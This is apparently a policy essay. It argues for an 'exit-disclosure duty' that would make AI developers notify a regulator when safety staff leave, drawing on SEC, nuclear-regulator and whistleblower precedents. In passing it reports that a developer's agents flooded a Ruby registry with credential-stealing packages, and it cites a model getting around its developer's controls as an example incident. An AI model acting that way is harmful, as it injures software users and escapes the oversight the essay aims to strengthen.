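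Supporters replied that a duty to report inside the company means little if the directors can ignore the report. One supporter, William Simon, thought even much stricter duties would be compatible with companies' legitimate interest in confidentiality. Part of the reasoning is that the lawyer's client is the company, not its executives, so a lawyer who helps an executive hide a fraud from the shareholders isn't protecting her client's confidences. Public Citizen (2003) defended the SEC's authority to make the rule.

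The SEC also expected only about ten disclosures a year from roughly 18,200 companies. An executive with nothing to hide would have had little reason to keep lawyers out of meetings. The objection is stronger for an executive who isn't sure whether a plan is legal, because that is when a lawyer's advice is most useful and when inviting one to the meeting would have felt riskiest.

In early 2003 the SEC offered an alternative in which the company would report the withdrawal, much as a developer would under an exit-disclosure duty.

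| | 2002 proposal | 2003 alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | The lawyer reasonably believes that a violation is under way or about to happen | The lawyer reasonably concludes that there is substantial evidence of one |
| Outside lawyer | Withdraws and tells the SEC | Withdraws and tells the company in writing |
| In-house lawyer | Keeps the job, but tells the SEC which documents she disowns | Keeps the job, but stops work on the matter and tells the company in writing |
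| Who informs the SEC | The lawyer, within one business day | The company, in a public filing within two business days |
| If the company files nothing | Not relevant | The lawyer may tell the SEC herself |

The alternative also covered a lawyer who reasonably believed the company had dismissed her for reporting a violation. She would notify the chief legal officer, and the company would have to disclose that notice as well. Making the company file addressed some of the objections about lawyers' duty of secrecy, but probably not the fear that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers, because an executive who worries about a disclosure won't care much who files it.

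The SEC adopted the internal reporting duty in January 2003 and put off a decision on noisy withdrawal. Public Citizen attributed the delay to groups representing corporate lawyers and their clients. The SEC does not appear to have adopted either version of noisy withdrawal since, so nobody has been able to observe whether clients would have stopped talking to their lawyers.

The bar's argument applies only partly to AI. A company decides what to tell its lawyer, but a tester discovers a dangerous capability by running the test, and the company needs someone to run it. Managers could more easily keep her out of the later discussion, where she would learn whether anyone had acted on the result. The 2003 alternative also tied the filing to a particular reason, so every filing would have amounted to an accusation. Requiring a notice for every departure avoids that problem, though the list of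 disagreements brings some of it back.

### Chilling-effect letters at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, looks for signs that workers have stopped raising concerns, without waiting for someone to resign. According to the NRC's *The Importance of Paying Attention to “Chill”* (2012), the problem is a perception that managers are suppressing or discouraging safety concerns, whether by discriminating against people or by responding slowly or not at all. The NRC calls this a chilling effect when one person has the perception and a chilled work environment when a group shares it.

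Because the definition depends on what workers perceive, a company can create a chilled environment without breaking the law. The NRC (1996) warned in a policy statement that workers may stop raising concerns if they merely believe a colleague has suffered for doing so. Its manual, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Congressman Upton to Chairman Jaczko*, adds that a single event, decision or change of policy can be enough.

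When the NRC finds such an environment, it can send the plant a chilling-effect letter. The letter is meant to ensure that the plant encourages workers at every level to raise concerns without fear and that managers deal with those concerns promptly, according to an NRC post reproduced by Kearney (2016). The post was about Watts Bar, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant where the trouble was in the operations department. Some workers in such cases had told the NRC that they might hesitate to talk even to the agency.

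One letter went to a research reactor known as MURR. An NRC investigation there, which had ended in October 2000, identified no specific violation of the agency's rules but confirmed that staff were reluctant to take safety concerns to managers because they feared retaliation. The NRC wanted to know what the managers were doing about it.

Power Magazine's *Safety Culture Scrutinized at U.S. Nuclear Plant* reports that the NRC sent a letter to the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in August 2013, partly because allegations had been increasing since 2010. They included 19 about workers' freedom to raise safety concerns. The plant's officials had to meet the NRC the following January and describe what they had done in response. It is hard to judge whether such letters make workers more willing to raise concerns, because a later fall in allegations could mean that workers trust their managers again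 or that they have given up on the regulator.

Wolf Creek also suggests that an AI regulator could watch for a sudden increase in critical replies from departing staff, which could mean that objections are no longer getting through inside the company. People who are afraid of their managers but still trust the regulator will take their objections to the regulator instead. If they trust neither, the regulator will hear nothing from them and could easily mistake their silence for contentment.

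A formal channel doesn't guarantee that people will feel safe using it. The NRC has programmes through which its own staff can register disagreements and have them formally evaluated. In January 2018 it circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals against staff who had raised concerns or differing views. A manager who had run those programmes for years wrote the study. Lochbaum (2018) concluded in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that fear of reprisal discouraged staff from speaking up. He was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, but the programmes had clearly not resolved concerns about reprisals.

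### A similar response after a dismissal

The most useful feature of these letters is that the NRC can ask for a response without deciding whether anyone broke the law, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could require a developer to explain, within 30 days of dismissing any member of its safety staff, how it was making sure that the others would still speak up. The regulator would not need to know whether the dismissal was fair, and a company that had dismissed someone for stealing model weights would answer the same questions as one that had dismissed a critic.

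The regulator should ask specific questions, or the developer will just send its training slides. It could ask what managers told the remaining staff about the dismissal, which outside organisations staff may talk to and through which apps, and whom they can ask when they aren't sure. It could then ask a few of the staff what they had understood, and check whether that matches the developer's answers.

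The requirement should apply to every dismissal from a covered role. If it applied only to people who had raised objections, they would become harder to dismiss than other staff. That protection would be useful, but it would also give managers a reason to discourage objections. The regulator would also need the legal power to demand an answer. The NRC has strong leverage over nuclear plants because they operate under its licence, but AI developers currently have no equivalent licence to lose.

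A drop in reported concerns would also be harder to detect in a team of 60 people than at a nuclear plant. The NRC noted in 1996 that the industry raised and resolved hundreds of concerns every day, so inspectors could notice when a department stopped raising them. A safety team might raise a handful of serious objections in a year, and a fall from five to two could easily be chance.

### What OpenAI's dismissed researchers said about their colleagues

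The duty would address events like the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had until the week before. They said that open disagreement had been normal and that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent experts. Everyone was "left guessing where the line is", they wrote, if conduct that was normal in September could lead to sudden dismissal in October.

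OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", the Associated Press reported. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeatedly denied punishing the three employees for being outspoken and also denied abandoning a recent safety commitment. Forlini reports that the company answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

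The two sides are partly arguing about different things. OpenAI's denial is about why it dismissed three people, while the letter's claim is about how the dismissals affected everyone else. Both could be right, because even a fully justified dismissal can frighten staff who don't know the reason for it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, so it should have found it easy to tell staff and the regulator in writing who may talk to METR and how. If the policies were still changing, as the researchers say, writing them down would have been harder but more useful.

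The researchers are weak witnesses on the extent of the fear. They had lost their jobs the week before, had an obvious interest in the outcome and were describing other people's feelings, though they knew those colleagues well. According to the letter, 394 employees had recently signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing automated AI development, which suggests that many had been willing to speak publicly. But there had been similar complaints before. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a chilling effect on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

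A survey could help settle the question, but nobody appears to have published one comparing how willing OpenAI's staff were to object before and after the dismissals. There also seems to be no representative survey of safety staff across the developers. Even a good survey from October 2026 would show only how staff react to dismissals, because no exit-disclosure duty existed at the time.

### How often speaking up goes badly

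Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. The figure is a range because published accounts didn't always record what had happened.

| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| A better career afterwards | 17–30% |

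Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 of the 30 before they spoke. At least 14 had faced social pressure, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A routine letter from a regulator might help most with this doubt, if the regulator visibly acts on the replies.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger to someone who answers such a letter. The cases were all well known, and a person who becomes famous for exposing wrongdoing has usually had a public fight with a large organisation. But the sample leaves out everyone who was too frightened to speak, so it can't show how many people stay silent out of fear. Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two who had leaked American government secrets later lost it. A regulator that promises confidentiality should expect leavers to ask what happens if their identity gets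 out anyway.

### Why it helps if everyone files

One way to protect departing staff is to ensure that a filing reveals nothing about them. Suppose nine safety staff leave a developer in a year, two of them over a safety dispute, and a recruiter finds out whom the company's filings covered.

Under the simple rule, the company files two notices, and the recruiter knows that both people left over safety. If the duty applies to every departure, the company files nine notices, and the recruiter knows only that each person has a two in nine chance of having left over safety. He would have estimated the same chance from knowing that the person had left, which he could have seen on LinkedIn. Economists call this pooling, because people with something to hide and people with nothing to hide behave the same way.

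A legislature could easily break the pooling by accident, for example by exempting leavers who sign a statement that they have no safety concerns, to save paperwork. The seven others would sign, since it would do them no harm, and the two remaining notices would again identify the people with a complaint, even if the company put no pressure on anyone.

Replies to the regulator's letter have the same weakness. If both people with a complaint reply but only one of the other seven does, anyone who learns who replied can be 67% sure that any one of them complained. The regulator should therefore ask every leaver to return the same short form, with a box for "nothing to add", and keep the list of replies secret. Someone who is ill or grieving could still ignore the form, and a few missing forms would do little harm as long as most people without a complaint returned theirs.

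The list of recent disagreements can't pool people in this way, because it exists to distinguish them. The regulator could still partly separate the list from any one person's departure by having every developer report all its significant safety disagreements each quarter, whether or not anyone had left. Omar's memo would then reach the regulator even if he stayed for ten years, so his manager would have no reason to connect it with the risk that he might leave. The drawbacks are that the regulator would receive many more objections, and that a manager who dislikes written objections in general would have even more reason to discourage them.

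### When an investigation gives the source away

Even if nobody leaks a form, the company can learn something from what the regulator does next. If inspectors ask about virus tests two weeks after Marta leaves, her former manager will guess who told them.

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse this problem as a game with three players in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). An agent may misbehave, a monitor sees what the agent does, and a principal wants to step in when the monitor reports misbehaviour. Nobody can verify the report, and the agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal steps in. Here the agent might be a manager, the monitor a tester and the principal the regulator.

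Their central result is that a principal, such as a regulator, who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. Suppose a manager warns a tester that she will lose her bonus if the regulator looks into the April release. If the regulator investigates only after complaints, the manager never has to carry out a threat that works, because the tester stays silent and no investigation follows.

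Suppose the regulator also investigates one release in five at random. The manager will then sometimes face an investigation even though the person he threatened said nothing. He must either punish her anyway or show that the threat was empty. If punishing her would cost him $500,000 in expected legal trouble, keeping up the threat costs him an average of $100,000 per release (0.2 × $500,000). He may decide that the threat isn't worth making.

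The principal therefore has to make its actions a less reliable sign that someone has reported, by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes not acting on one. An AI regulator could do the first fairly easily by inspecting some releases at random. The second would be very hard to defend if it meant ignoring a credible report that a company had skipped a virus test. Frequent routine inspections are the better choice, though they cost more. If inspectors visited after every major release, their arrival would not reveal whether anyone had complained, and a complaint would affect only where they looked.

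### Adding noise to the answers

A related idea is to obscure individual answers. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

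Some workers answered in the ordinary way. For the others, the survey system changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand and told the workers that at least one in every five recorded answers would be a yes, so nobody who said yes would be the only one. A supervisor who got hold of the records could not have known whether a recorded yes was the worker's own answer.

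| Behaviour | Workers who reported it when asked directly | Increase when the system added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

Researchers can subtract the noise because they know how much they added. If everyone had said no, 20% of the recorded answers would still be yes. If the recorded share is 26%, the extra six points come from the 80% of answers that the system would have left alone, so the true share is 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5%. Using this method, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that, across all the groups with added noise, 13.5% of workers reported threats, 5.7% physical harassment and 7.7% sexual harassment.

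The low figures for direct questions suggest that giving people an occasion to speak may not be enough. Independent interviewers asked these workers plainly, at times the workers had suggested, and most of those who had suffered physical or sexual harassment apparently still said no. Most of those who had been threatened, however, seem to have reported it even when asked directly. Spending more time building rapport did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did removing the names of the worker's team and supervisor. An AI regulator that asks by letter might therefore get fewer honest answers than it hopes for.

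The experiment is also limited because workers had to trust the researchers to add the noise as promised. Some may have responded to the assurance that the system was safe without understanding how it worked, a possibility Boudreau and colleagues examined. They chose to have the system change the answers because, in an older method where people roll a die to decide whether to answer truthfully, frightened people tend to ignore the die and say no.

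Most victims were also isolated. In production teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did so was only 8%. For physical harassment it was 14%. An organisation that acted only after two people complained would have missed most cases. An AI regulator that waited for a second leaver to mention the same test would risk the same mistake.

A regulator could use this method to measure the chilling effect itself, which otherwise leaves little evidence. Every six months, it could ask all 60 safety staff at a developer whether they had kept a safety objection to themselves for fear of the consequences. Suppose three would truthfully say yes. The system picks 12 people at random and records a yes for each, whatever they answer. The file then contains 14 or 15 yeses, and someone who stole it would have about a one in five chance of being right if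 they assumed any given yes was true. The regulator's estimate of the true number would typically be wrong by a little under one person. If the system instead gave each person a separate 20% chance of a changed answer, the typical error would be nearly four people, too large to be useful when the true number is three.

If the estimate rose from three to 12 after a dismissal, the regulator could send the company something like a chilling-effect letter without relying on any individual's complaint. The survey would not show what the 12 had been afraid to say.

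### A named leaver with a distinctive complaint

Noise works for the workers in Bangladesh because they all answer the same yes-or-no question and the researchers need only the totals. A computer can add the noise by changing a no to a yes. A regulator that hears from Marta needs to know which test the company skipped, when, and who decided to skip it, and a computer can't add a believable account of a missing virus test to somebody else's form.

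The small number of leavers is also a problem. With nine leavers a year, changing a fifth of the answers would produce one or two false complaints, which the regulator would have to investigate alongside two real ones. The regulator could hardly accuse a company of hiding a risk based on an answer that the regulator itself might have generated.

The regulator can still make the source less obvious. It could use an inspection that was already due to request the records of every virus test the company had planned since January, rather than just the test Marta mentioned. It could also wait a few months before asking, unless the model is about to be released.

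The exchange of statements suggested earlier would undo this protection, because it would send Marta's words to her former employer. That exchange suits someone like Korbak, who wants to answer the company's public accusations. Marta should be able to mark her statement as for the regulator only. The regulator could then use it to decide what to inspect but, in fairness to the company, could not use it as evidence against the company unless the records supported it.

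How well any of this hides Marta depends on how many people knew about the skipped test. She objected at a team meeting, so if eight colleagues were there, the company has nine possible sources, though Marta is the most obvious because she has just left. If she had been the only person who knew, the inspection would identify her however carefully the regulator disguised it. She would then have to rely on the law against retaliation, which can compensate her only after her former employer has harmed her.

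## Whether a stronger rule would hold as a whole

Each repair suggested so far closes a gap in one phrase of the simple rule. A company would face all the repairs together, so a legislature also needs to know whether they work in combination and what a determined company would try next. As a single rule, they would look something like this:

> "A large developer must notify the regulator, in confidence, within ten business days when a person who regularly does safety work on any of its models stops doing it, for any reason. It must notify the regulator again if that person leaves the company within 12 months of the first notice. Safety work means testing models for dangerous capabilities, designing or approving safeguards, advising on whether a model is safe to release, or writing the developer's published account of its risks. This applies whoever employs the person and wherever she works.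 The notice must describe how the work ended, what remains unfinished and any differences of opinion about safety in the past 12 months, but need not give a reason. The regulator must separately ask the person the same questions, and must not open either answer until it has both or the deadline has passed."

The exemptions for parental and medical leave, the six-month minimum for contractors and the round of replies would go in separate clauses.

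### How the parts interact

Some parts of the rule support each other. The 12-month look-back starts only when the company reports a tester's move to other work, so if the company did not report the move, she would stay covered for as long as she worked there. The law should state this expressly. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue that the company owes no notice of her departure because it never gave notice of her move.

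Other parts of the rule conflict. The duty covers departures that involve no broken law, but the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that federal immunity protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Marta, who left after her company skipped a virus test, might not suspect a violation, so she could lack that immunity if describing the test in her statement revealed a trade secret. A state could shield her from claims under its own law, but Congress might have to widen the federal immunity.

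The separate statements also depend on the company's view of who is covered. If it decides that Marta wasn't safety staff, it files nothing, the regulator never writes to her, and the regulator receives neither account. The rule should therefore let anyone who thinks she meets the duties test send in a statement without being asked, and the regulator could then ask the company why it had not filed.

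A company could also hide a serious objection by reporting too much. It could list every minor disagreement from a year of meetings for everyone who left, and put the objection about the virus test on page 40. The rule could limit the form to disagreements that the person raised with a manager about a particular test, safeguard, release or risk report. It could also require the most serious to be listed first, but the company would still decide which those were.

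### Where avoidance would move next

The words "whoever employs the person" cover a tester on an agency's payroll, but they fit less well when an independent organisation tests a model under a partnership with the developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the federal bill protects a developer's own contractors but not these outside researchers, who may be among the first to see that a company has reported its results selectively. They propose covering anyone who gets access to a non-public system under a written agreement. An exit-disclosure duty could use the same test and require a notice when that access ends. Otherwise a developer could replace its own testers with an outside group and later drop that group without disclosing it.

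A company could also employ its testers through a subsidiary. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, had a similar gap. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Most of those subsidiaries presumably existed for ordinary business reasons, but their employees still lacked clear protection for eight years.

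An exit-disclosure duty could use SB 53's definition of an affiliate to add up staff across a corporate group, as the law already does with revenue. In the text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a company's affiliates include anyone who controls it, anyone it controls and anyone with the same controlling owner, even through intermediaries. A tester at a London subsidiary would then count. But a Californian regulator could fine the parent company more easily than it could interview her, and European privacy law might limit what the parent could send about her. A partner company in which the developer held only a minority stake could fall outside the definition.

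A company could exploit the duties test by giving departing safety staff permanent adviser posts. Because the test sets no minimum share of working time, it is easy to show that someone has started safety work but hard to show that she has stopped. A departing tester who agrees to comment on releases for two hours a month still "regularly" advises on them, so the company could claim for years that her role had never ended. The rule should therefore treat either of two visible changes as the end of her role: moving from employee to adviser, or losing access to the models she used to test. The company could avoid the second change by leaving her access on, though its security team would probably object.

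The redrafted rule does nothing about a developer that never creates safety posts. Such a developer could spread the tests among engineers who each run one or two a year, or have AI systems run them all, so nobody would leave a covered role. The headcount reports suggested earlier would reveal this, but a law about departures can't make a company hire anyone, and that would take a law requiring the tests themselves.

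### What 30 filings would tell a regulator

Suppose a developer has 200 safety staff and 30 leave in a year, six of them over safety concerns. A regulator who knew only these totals would estimate a 20% chance that any given departure was over safety concerns.

If the simple rule worked perfectly, the company would file six notices, and the regulator could stop worrying about the other 24 departures. If avoidance cut the filings to two, four of the 28 unfiled departures, or about 14%, would still be over safety. The lack of a notice would then lower the regulator's estimate of the chance that a departure was over safety only from 20% to 14%, which should not be very reassuring.

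The redrafted rule would produce 30 notices because the company must file one for everyone who leaves. A notice alone therefore leaves the estimate at 20%, and the regulator has to rely on the answers. If we ignore the company's list of disagreements, which it may have trimmed, and assume that the 24 other leavers have no safety complaint, the table applies to both rules. The company largely decides how many of the six cases the regulator hears about under the simple rule, while the leavers decide this under the redrafted rule.

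| Safety departures the regulator learns of | Share of the six who must be candid under the redrafted rule | Safety departures among the rest | Chance that any one of the rest was over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 3 of 27 | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 2 of 26 | 8% |
| 6 | 100% | 0 of 24 | 0% |

If only a third of the six are candid, the regulator gets no more reassurance than it got from the simple rule once developers were avoiding it, and it has 15 times as many forms to read. In the Bangladeshi survey described earlier, only about a quarter of the workers who had suffered physical or sexual harassment seem to have said so when asked directly, so a third is not an especially pessimistic guess.

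Even then, the regulator would be better off than under the simple rule, because it would have the names of the other 28 and a list of the work each had left unfinished. Suppose it interviewed all of them, and two of the four who had kept quiet about safety told it their concerns in person. The chance that any one of the remaining 26 had kept quiet about safety would then fall to 8%. If the regulator could hold only ten interviews and chose people at random, it would have an 85% chance of interviewing at least one of the four, although that person might still say nothing.

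### When a company would rather not file

These figures assume that the company files. Leaving conscience aside, it will do so if

p(F + R) > S

where p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, R is the further harm of getting caught, and S is the cost of an honest filing.

Nobody has set a fine for breaching an exit-disclosure duty, but it could match the one in SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025), that law bases penalties on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them.

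S depends mostly on what the regulator does next. In the earlier hiring example, a troublesome departure cost $200,000 in lawyers' and managers' time, and a delayed release cost $20 million. If an honest filing has a one in 20 chance of causing that delay, S is $1.2 million. The table shows how large R must be for filing to be cheaper when F is $1 million.

| Cost of an honest filing (S) | 10% chance of detection | 25% chance | 50% chance |
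|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (staff time only) | More than $1 million | The fine is enough | The fine is enough |
| $1.2 million (a one in 20 risk of delay) | More than $11 million | More than $3.8 million | More than $1.4 million |
| $20.2 million (a certain delay) | More than $201 million | More than $79.8 million | More than $39.4 million |

If an honest filing costs a developer more than $1 million, the fine alone can't make filing worthwhile, even if the regulator catches every missing notice. Whether the developer files then depends on R.

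A larger fine would help in the cases in the middle of the table. SB 53's cap was $10 million until legislators cut it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine at that cap would be $2.5 million, which is more than the $1.2 million cost of filing but less than the cost of a delay that was certain to happen. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliating against whistleblowers. If a missing notice carried a fine on that scale, a developer with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million. The expected fine would then outweigh even a certain delay if the chance of detection was above about 40%.

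R can be larger still. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products were and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". The state has yet to prove these claims, and they don't concern a departure. But hiding a departure could make such a case much worse for a company, which would struggle to persuade a jury that it had taken warnings seriously if it had concealed the exit of the person who gave them.

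Relying on R is a problem because most of it comes only if something goes wrong. A manager who is sure that a model is harmless will estimate R as close to zero and see little reason to file. If she is wrong, her company is the one the regulator most needed to hear from.

A company might also think it has less to lose by intimidating a departing employee than by filing the notice. LawAI notes that California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of SB 53's cap, although the whistleblower can also sue for damages. If missing notices usually come to light because the departing employee complains, raising only the fine for not filing would leave the company with a strong motive to keep that employee quiet.

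### Finding the filings that never arrived

Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising R, because much of the work is comparing lists. California employers already report each employee's wages to the state every quarter. A regulator with a confidential list of safety staff could check it against these reports for people who had dropped off the payroll without a disclosure notice. This would catch an ordinary resignation within a few months, but would miss internal transfers, contractors, anyone abroad and anyone on a long paid notice period.

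A departing employee can fill some of these gaps if she knows that a notice is due. Morrison Foerster explains that SB 53 already requires developers to give covered employees a yearly statement of their rights, which the employees must acknowledge. The statement could include one more sentence, saying that employees should receive a copy of the company's filing when they leave. The copy should include only the dates and the type of departure, because an employee who had seen the company's list of disagreements could no longer give an independent account. If she didn't receive a copy, she could tell the regulator.

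Random interviews would also help the regulator find missing notices, since someone who has just left a team usually knows who else has left. The regulator could ask each person for the names of colleagues who had left or changed jobs in the past year and check those names against the notices.

The law could also require a senior officer to certify every quarter that the company had reported all the departures it had to. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. A similar exemption might protect an officer who had only trusted the personnel department, so the certificate should state that she had compared the notices with payroll and access records.

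Rewards for tips are more doubtful. A few federal whistleblower laws pay people for valuable information, and the SEC pays them up to 30% of what it collects. At that rate, the largest reward from a $1 million fine would be $300,000, well below the median annual pay of the Anthropic engineers mentioned earlier. That would not tempt an engineer who expected to lose her career.

Together these methods could detect more missing notices than any one of them alone. Suppose payroll matching finds 60% of missing notices, leavers' complaints find 30% and tips find 10%, all independently. The combined chance of detection is then about 75% (1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9). For a contractor in London, payroll matching finds nothing, and the chance falls to 37%. These percentages are guesses, but the drop shows why a company that wanted to hide departures would start with contractors and foreign affiliates.

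### What regulators can check today

Some regulators have strong legal powers but few staff to use them. The European Union's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Eight think tanks asked the European Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). AI Founders expected enforcement to depend on complaints for now. Still, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information within three weeks of the powers taking effect, according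 to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

California is in a weaker position. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Later events partly support this. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The state can therefore compel answers, but in this case it did so only after the attack was public knowledge.

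Outsiders can sometimes check whether a developer has published the documents it should. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control. But outsiders can't tell when a confidential notice is missing, so an exit-disclosure duty that protected leavers' privacy would depend almost entirely on the regulator.

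Processing the notices would at least take little staff time. If five developers each filed 30 a year, and an official spent two hours on each form and three on each interview, the total would be 750 hours. Investigating one departure in ten for two weeks each would add 1,200 hours, bringing the work to slightly more than one full-time job. A careful clerk could handle the forms and interviews, but the investigations would need someone who can tell whether a skipped virus test mattered, and regulators are short of such people.

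### The case for other measures instead

An opponent could accept all this and still think an exit-disclosure duty a poor use of a legislature's time, because it tracks people rather than the models that pose the danger. The rule would need a paragraph of definitions, a list of names and five methods of detection just to inform a regulator that someone has left, and the regulator would then have to persuade that person to talk. In the hypothetical company, the duty would lead to at most six useful conversations a year, each after the person had lost her access to the models.

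The same effort could go into measures that deal with the danger more directly. Stronger whistleblower protection would let a tester speak while she still had her job and could see the results. With wider incident reporting, the state would learn what a model had done. Outside evaluators working at the company could watch the tests even when every employee was content or too frightened to object. A developer can easily avoid a disclosure duty by changing a researcher's title, but it couldn't easily avoid the evaluators if the law required their approval before a model's release.

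Political attention is limited too. Legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, according to the Assembly committee. A company facing a new bill might accept a duty to report departures to avoid admitting evaluators, which would leave the public with the weaker measure.

In late 2026 California seemed more open to stronger measures. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. OpenAI had asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But the recommendations are not law. No state law requires developers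 to undergo an audit, and a mandatory register of AI auditors starts only in 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

The argument is strongest for evaluators and weakest for incident reporting, where the definition of a reportable incident has already affected what gets reported. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. OpenAI did report that attack to the EU, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident may be part of the reason.

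Incident rules can also give a company a reason not to look for problems. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53's quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can tell the state less by assessing less. Companies have the same incentive to skip exit interviews. Definitions may also remain unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

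### What a departure notice can add

A departure is easier to establish than most incidents. The regulator doesn't need access to the model, or an expert who understands it, to confirm that the person who tested it has left. Nor does anyone have to show that the company broke a law, that a model caused harm or that a risk was catastrophic. A rule based on departures fits the Institute for Law & AI's recommendation to define incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, instead of by the developer's judgement of the risk.

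The reply is weaker than it looks, because a departure is a clear event only if everyone agrees that the person was safety staff. A company could argue for years over cases like the adviser who works two hours a month or the tester at a foreign partner, just as companies argue about incidents. But these disputes concern a minority of departures, and a regulator can settle many of them with a payroll record or an access log.

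If a legislature could pass only one measure, it should choose independent evaluators with real access, because they could find a dangerous model even if nobody had resigned over it. An exit-disclosure duty costs much less and could start sooner, so it is easier to justify as an addition, especially while there are still few evaluators. Evaluators could also learn from the notices whom to ask about an unfinished test. If a developer ended an evaluator's access halfway through an assessment, the same notice would be due within ten business days, and both sides would be asked the same questions as after a staff departure.
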